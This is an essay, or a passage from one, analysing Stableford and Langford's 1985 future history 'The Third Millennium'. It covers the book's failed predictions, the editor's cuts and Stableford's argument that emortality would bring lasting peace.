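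Langford also regretted that he couldn't fit in his joke version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which robots would spare authorized government personnel, kill intruders, and defend themselves with lethal weapons because robots are expensive. It was probably a better guess about military robots than the Dostoevsky joke.

### Sorting the reasoning from the play

Langford's explanations make it possible to sort the main examples, although several belong under more than one heading.

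| Event in the book | Reason for including it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Early warming and a late ice age | Known climate processes, with both directions covered | Extrapolation |
| Three engineered plagues | Biotechnology makes them possible; the number is a hedge | Extrapolation |
| Nuclear strikes in the 21st century | The authors thought such wars highly likely | Extrapolation |
| No nuclear strikes after 2079 | Nine more centuries of history to write | Plot requirement |
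| The sinking of Japan | A real earthquake risk, and a reply to a co-author | Extrapolation and play |
| The vegetarian *Tyrannosaurus* | People with the technology would enjoy it | Play, with some extrapolation |
| The suicidal robot | People want to build artificial people; also a joke about Marvin | Play, with some extrapolation |
| The destruction of Ceres | A plug for Bob Shaw | Play |

A reader could not have drawn up this table from the book alone. An ordinary work of futurology gives the reasoning for its forecasts, so the reader can see which claims are supported by argument. The narrators of *The Third Millennium* would not mention that the wars stopped because an author was bored. They report everything in the same past tense and present dinosaurs and famines alike as historical fact.

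Reynolds made the problem worse. Stableford told Morgan that Reynolds cut whatever looked like an explanation and demanded 23 extra "jokes" from Langford to fill the space and make the book friendlier. The cuts removed many of the signs of extrapolation, and the added jokes had the same tone as the rest of the text.

The reader at encyclopedia.lol noted that three pathogens attack together in one of the last big plagues, and that the American medical system easily overcomes them, with no explanation of how. The printed text doesn't show whether Stableford, a biologist, wrote a good account of the treatment that Reynolds then cut, or whether the Americans recover simply because the history has to continue.

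### Dates that have passed

In *The Third Millennium*, Israel drops a nuclear weapon on Libya in 2011. There was a real war in Libya that year, and NATO aircraft bombed the country, but the war began as an uprising against Muammar Gaddafi and nobody used nuclear weapons. Calling the book speculation fully excuses this error. Stableford and Langford thought that somebody would probably use such a weapon, and because they were writing the book as a history, they had to say who, where and when. In 1985 Langford was already joking about the excuses they would make when the bombing didn't happen.

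The same excuse applies to the Channel Tunnel, whose opening the narrators mention along with an electronic headline in *The Times*, "CONTINENT NO LONGER CUT OFF". The real tunnel opened in 1994, before the book's history begins. The leaders of the team that invents the interstellar drive are "two happily married chaps", evidently married to each other, a detail that Langford expected to outrage fundamentalists. It has proved more accurate, as the Netherlands became the first country to allow same-sex marriage in 2001.

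The Soviet Union's survival is harder to excuse. The encyclopedia.lol reader called the survival of both superpowers for hundreds of years perhaps the book's biggest miss. The Soviet Union was 62 years old when the book came out, and it broke up in December 1991, eight years before the history starts. Stableford and Langford can't be blamed for not foreseeing that date, but they seem to have kept the Soviet state because it existed in 1985, a habit Langford had mocked in Kahn. They did imagine the end of its beliefs, and Langford expected the Soviets to resent the suggestion that their Marxism was the last of the world's great, doomed religions. Hackett came closer by imagining a sudden Soviet collapse, which Langford had thought as feeble as waking from a dream, though Hackett's version involved a bomb on Minsk.

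Speculation lets a writer choose among possible events, but an assumption he never examines isn't really speculation. According to the *Futures Studies* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, science fiction writers have the advantage of not having to justify their details, so they can survey a greater range of possibilities than professional futurists. *The Third Millennium* makes poor use of that freedom by having two superpowers last for centuries.

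Computer networks are a similar case. The encyclopedia.lol reader found very little in the book about the future of computing and networks, though biotechnology plays a large part. The book does include artificial intelligences and people who receive information directly into their brains. But networks have changed how people work, shop, argue and fight, so leaving them out removes a cause from nearly every chapter and affects more of the book than the missing bomb over Libya, which is a single event.

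The book's date is only a partial excuse. Kahn and Wiener had given about a dozen pages to electronics, computers, automation and information processing in 1967. By 1985 at least one of the authors was coming across the subject himself. In *Ansible 43*, the May and June issue of his newsletter, Langford (1985) printed the number of his electronic mailbox on Prestel, a British service that sent pages of text over telephone lines. In the same issue he listed the year's Hugo Award nominations, with William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, a novel about hackers in a worldwide computer network, first on the list.

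Science fiction writers had missed computers before. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction*, another entry with Nicholls's and Langford's initials, blames early writers' preoccupation with robots, and says such errors are often more interesting than successes because they add to social history. Langford's page on *The Third Millennium* notes that the project began with biology and sociology, which is probably a simpler reason for the book's neglect of computers. Langford may also have been wary of the subject after watching the pundits of 1982 promise everyone 38.61 home computers, an absurd number, though they were right that ownership would grow.

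*Ansible 43* also reports Martin Hoare's convention talk on hacking, in which he showed by example that computer crime does not pay, because the equipment takes so long to set up that it is obsolete before it works. The authors put Hoare into the book, but gave him the free-fall alcohol machine rather than anything to do with hacking.

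## The argument that long life would bring peace

Stableford and Langford needed survivors in the year 3000 and had chosen to be optimistic, but they also had a reason for expecting peace. Stableford explained it to Morgan in 2001, in a few sentences that break down into six steps:

1. An ecological catastrophe is coming, and wars with atomic and biological weapons are highly likely.
2. The survivors recognize that they must manage the ecology of the whole planet.
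3. Genetic engineering makes management on that scale feasible.
4. Genetic engineering also lengthens human life dramatically.
5. People who expect to live for centuries have to plan for the long term.
6. Lasting peace follows.

Stableford claimed only that it was "possible to imagine" events going this way. He also described permanent peace as a corollary of global ecological management. Long life would therefore contribute to peace indirectly, by giving people a reason to keep managing the planet, which presumably requires them not to fight over it.

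### Emortality

The long-lived people in the book are "emortals", who are free from ageing and disease but can still die from accidents or violence. In Stableford's 1995 novella *Mortimer Gray's History of Death*, an eight-year-old girl who can expect to live to 800 nearly drowns in a shipwreck.

The word "emortality" is older than *The Third Millennium*, although Morgan credited Stableford with coining it. In the acknowledgements to his novel *Dark Ararat* (2002), Stableford credited it to Alvin Silverstein's popular science book *Conquest of Death* (1979). The contents page of the Portuguese translation, *Conquista da morte* (1981), supports his attribution, since five of the fifteen chapter titles use "emortality" or "emortals".

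Silverstein may not have been the first either. According to the *Immortality* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, which carries Stableford's and Langford's initials, the American writer Alan Harrington preferred the term. Harrington published a manifesto against death, *The Immortalist*, in 1969 and a novel on the theme, *Paradise 1*, in 1977. Silverstein discusses the manifesto, so he could have found the word there, although he uses "immortality" when summarizing Harrington's views. The idea was already in circulation by then. Silverstein also quotes Augustus Kinzel, president of the Salk Institute, who predicted in 1967 that accidents would become essentially the only cause of death.

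### Damage due in 150 years

Suppose a way of farming will ruin a region's soil in 150 years, and changing it would cost money now. A woman of 30 who expects to live to 80 will have been dead for a century by then. She may care about her descendants, but she would be paying for something she will never see. If she expects to live to 300, she has a selfish reason to pay, because she will be 180 when the soil fails and will have to live with the result for another 120 years.

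The risk of accidents weakens this reason only slightly. If emortals live 800 years on average and the risk of a fatal accident stays constant, about 83% of them will still be alive in 150 years.

Impatience is a bigger problem. Many people neglect their own old age even when it is only 30 years off. Someone who discounts the future by 3% a year, as an investor might, gives a loss 150 years away about one eighty-fourth of the weight of the same loss today. Even at 1% a year, it gets less than a quarter of the weight. The woman will live to see the soil fail, but she still has to care now about what happens to her then.

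The rise in life expectancy over the last century gives a rough test of this argument. The philosopher Michael Sandel, quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People*, put the average lifespan at 48 a century ago and 78 now, and asked whether people were more virtuous when they died younger. He was answering critics who feared that longer lives would erode the virtues, but his question is also awkward for Stableford, because the extra 30 years did not prevent two world wars. The test is weak, though, because much of the gain came from fewer deaths in childhood, and somebody who dies at 78 still won't see damage 150 years away.

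### Why survivors would cooperate

A catastrophe can show people that they depend on their neighbours' rivers and air, and discredit governments that refused to cooperate. It can also leave hungry people with less land, which gives them more reason to seize someone else's. The First World War led to the League of Nations and, 21 years after the armistice, to a second world war. The Second World War led to the United Nations, but also to a nuclear arms race that was still going on when Stableford and Langford were writing. Stableford told Morgan what the survivors would recognize, but didn't explain how they would agree on who should be in charge.

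The historian W. Warren Wagar also had cooperation follow catastrophe in *A Short History of the Future*, an imaginary history of the years 1995 to 2200. According to Publishers Weekly's review, a third world war kills six billion people and a democratic socialist world government follows. But around 2140 that government is replaced by a decentralized order, brought in by a movement called the Smalls.

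The dates in *The Third Millennium* are another problem for the argument. The last nuclear exchange comes in 2079 and the arms race winds down in the 22nd century, but the Los Angeles Times reviewer listed the emortals among the new races of the millennium's last 600 years, after about 2400. Lifespans may have been growing before then, but all or nearly all of the people who stopped using nuclear weapons must have been mortal, so long life can't have ended those wars.

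Stableford's wording allows for this, because he spoke of the need for global management being "recognised and secured". Disaster could make people recognize the need, and long life could later stop them from abandoning the effort. But short-lived people would then have to keep the peace on their own for about three centuries. If they can do that, it is hard to see why the world needs emortals to keep it afterwards.

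Memory is one possible answer. The Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer argued in another *Strange Horizons* interview that people who live a century or less lack a long-term perspective because they accumulate wisdom for only a few decades before dying. People who remembered a catastrophe for 500 years might be harder to lead into another. But such memories would help only with disasters that happened after emortality arrived, since nobody who remembered the bombs of the 21st century would still be alive.

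### A billion peasants

The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer's complaint about bioengineering as a panacea applies most directly to the third step. The reviewer thought Stableford and Langford would design an organism for every problem, and that scientists who think this way could not grasp how far people's motives depend on moral, religious, economic and political ideas.

The reviewer's best evidence is the book's removal of a billion peasants through enforced single-crop farming, presented as a technical choice. The reviewer first writes that the peasants are "eliminated" and later that they have been "exterminated", so it is unclear whether they die or lose their land and way of life. Either way, somebody enforced the policy and somebody profited from it.

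Enforced single-crop farming is a serious problem for the argument because it is itself a form of ecological management. The people in charge presumably wanted a reliable food supply. Expecting to live for 300 years would have made them want it even more, but would have given them no new reason to care about the peasants.

A personal stake in the future also depends on wealth and power. A rich emortal can move uphill when the sea rises, and the owner of a seed company may earn a fortune from a crop long before it fails. Even among equals, each of several billion emortals would suffer only a tiny share of the damage they caused, so all of them could want a healthy planet and still prefer that others make the sacrifices.

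But Stableford and Langford did consider politics. The sea-farming rents that start the United Nations' rise would also make it less dependent on its members' contributions. According to the reader at encyclopedia.lol, the United Nations keeps gaining power until giant corporations overcome it, so Stableford and Langford did not assume that one wise institution would stay in control. Their claim that people will plan ahead because they will live to see the results is also about motives, which the *Los Angeles Times* reviewer accused them of ignoring. The same reviewer praised the book for showing readers how to think as far ahead as humanity's survival requires.

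Stableford's argument still doesn't explain how people with different stakes would settle disputes. In 2001 he told Morgan that he expected big corporations to acquire "all the real power". He thought it would be nice if "heroic mavericks" could still make an impact, but admitted that he favoured independent scientists partly because they make better drama than government programmes.

Inequality would be worse if only some people became emortal. *Immortal ethics*, a paper on life extension, urges policymakers to prepare for a transition to parallel populations of mortals and immortals. If that happened, emortals would have the best reason to plan for the next 300 years, but they would be asking mortals to make sacrifices for a future that mortals would not live to see.

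Stableford's argument works best if nearly everybody lives for centuries, which writers rarely recommended. According to the *Immortality* entry, cheerful stories on the subject usually have a few privileged immortals in a world of mortals. George Bernard Shaw argued for universal longevity in his play *Back to Methuselah* (1921), and Karel Čapek replied in the preface to *The Makropoulos Secret* (1925) that long life would be a curse even for one person.

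Universal emortality would also crowd the planet unless people had very few children. The novella shows one way of managing this. Six men and six women raise the narrator as their only child, and by custom young adults leave parenthood to much older people.

### People with more to lose

By 2001 Stableford also thought that long-lived people would become cautious. He told Morgan that people come to expect comfort and safety as these become easier to attain. He predicted a reckless phase first, in which people with nanotechnology to repair their injuries and control their pain would take up extreme sports. Most people on Earth would then gradually settle for sedentary, low-risk lives. The adventurous would leave to colonize the solar system, and those who stayed behind would become even more set in their ways.

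Long life could promote peace more directly by making people less willing to fight. A mortal soldier of 30 risks losing about 50 years of life, while an emortal one risks losing centuries, so a government of emortals might have trouble raising an army. But frightened people sometimes attack first, and a government could send machines or mortals to fight instead.

Cautious people can still plan badly. The narrator of *Mortimer Gray's History of Death* has never learned to swim, because he believes modern ships are unsinkable. Everyone in his world is watching for comets when the sea bed splits open, overturns his ship and kills 1.9 million people. Stableford told Morgan that in the novels this disaster frightens "continental engineers" into building defences, which eventually fail. Most other changes to the planet are cosmetic, because people have come to treat the ecosphere as "a glorified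 suburban garden".

Walter Besant argued in his novel *The Inner House* (1888) that immortality would make society sterile, and many later writers agreed with him. Stableford's careful, long-lived people might keep the peace for a thousand years and still have a sterile society.

### Why readers missed it

Stableford said that Reynolds had cut the explanations and made Langford fill the space with 23 jokes. If so, readers in 1985 had little chance to judge the argument that long life would bring peace. The missing 25,000 words would have filled five chapters at 5,000 words each, the length Langford mentioned at Novacon.

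Cuts of this kind would damage the argument about long life more than the account of the merpeople, which would still work as a picture and a paragraph. Without the reasoning, peace and longevity become two separate developments. Kirkus Reviews listed them that way, without suggesting that longevity had helped to bring peace. Its reviewer wrote that by 3000 humanity has overcome its self-destructive urges, conquered the stars, divided into peaceful species and "achieved extreme longevity".

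Stableford's account deserves some caution, since he gave the figures sixteen years later and was clearly still annoyed. Langford confirmed in 1985 that the packager kept asking for light relief, but he didn't mention a cut on this scale. He writes on his page about the book that emortality "emerged as an important strand", which suggests the two may not have started with it as a thesis. Stableford had also kept developing the idea since then, and may have remembered the lost passages as clearer than they were.

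### The later stories and novels

Stableford called his later career an "absurdly stubborn and essentially quixotic quest" to get those "murdered explanations" on record. His first attempt was "...And He Not Busy Being Born" (1986), a mock biography in the tradition of Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, in which a man falls asleep and wakes in a utopia. The story's middle section summarizes the history in *The Third Millennium*.

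Stableford returned to the subject in *Mankind in the Third Millennium*, a sixteen-page essay published in the journal *Social Biology and Human Affairs* in 1989, after a version had appeared in Japanese. Both pieces were included in *Sexual Chemistry* (1991), his collection of sardonic stories about genetic engineering. Orion Books, which now publishes the stories, says the collection begins and ends with utopian fantasies about how humankind and the world in its care could be perfected.

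Stableford's six emortality novels, published between 1998 and 2002, gave him much more space to develop the argument, and he changed several parts of it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the catastrophe as an engineered pandemic, the Plague Wars, which nearly destroys humanity after people ignore warnings about the climate. Nanotechnology helps to extend life, and large groups of parents replace the nuclear family. The novels include several kinds of emortality, at least one of them flawed, and in the last novel a small group of mortals has to choose between them.

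The novels also give more attention to how emortals would feel, which Stableford's argument had largely taken for granted. *The Fountains of Youth* (2000), expanded from the Mortimer Gray novella, is the supposed autobiography of a historian of death. According to Simon's Book Blog (2001), the form suited an exploration of what the abolition of death might do to people's minds. Despite the peace, factions are still arguing over the destiny of the human race at the end. Kirkus Reviews called the book "stuffed with ideas" but too pedantic to be fully satisfying as a novel. Fifteen years earlier, Kirkus had liked *The Third Millennium* apart from its explanations.
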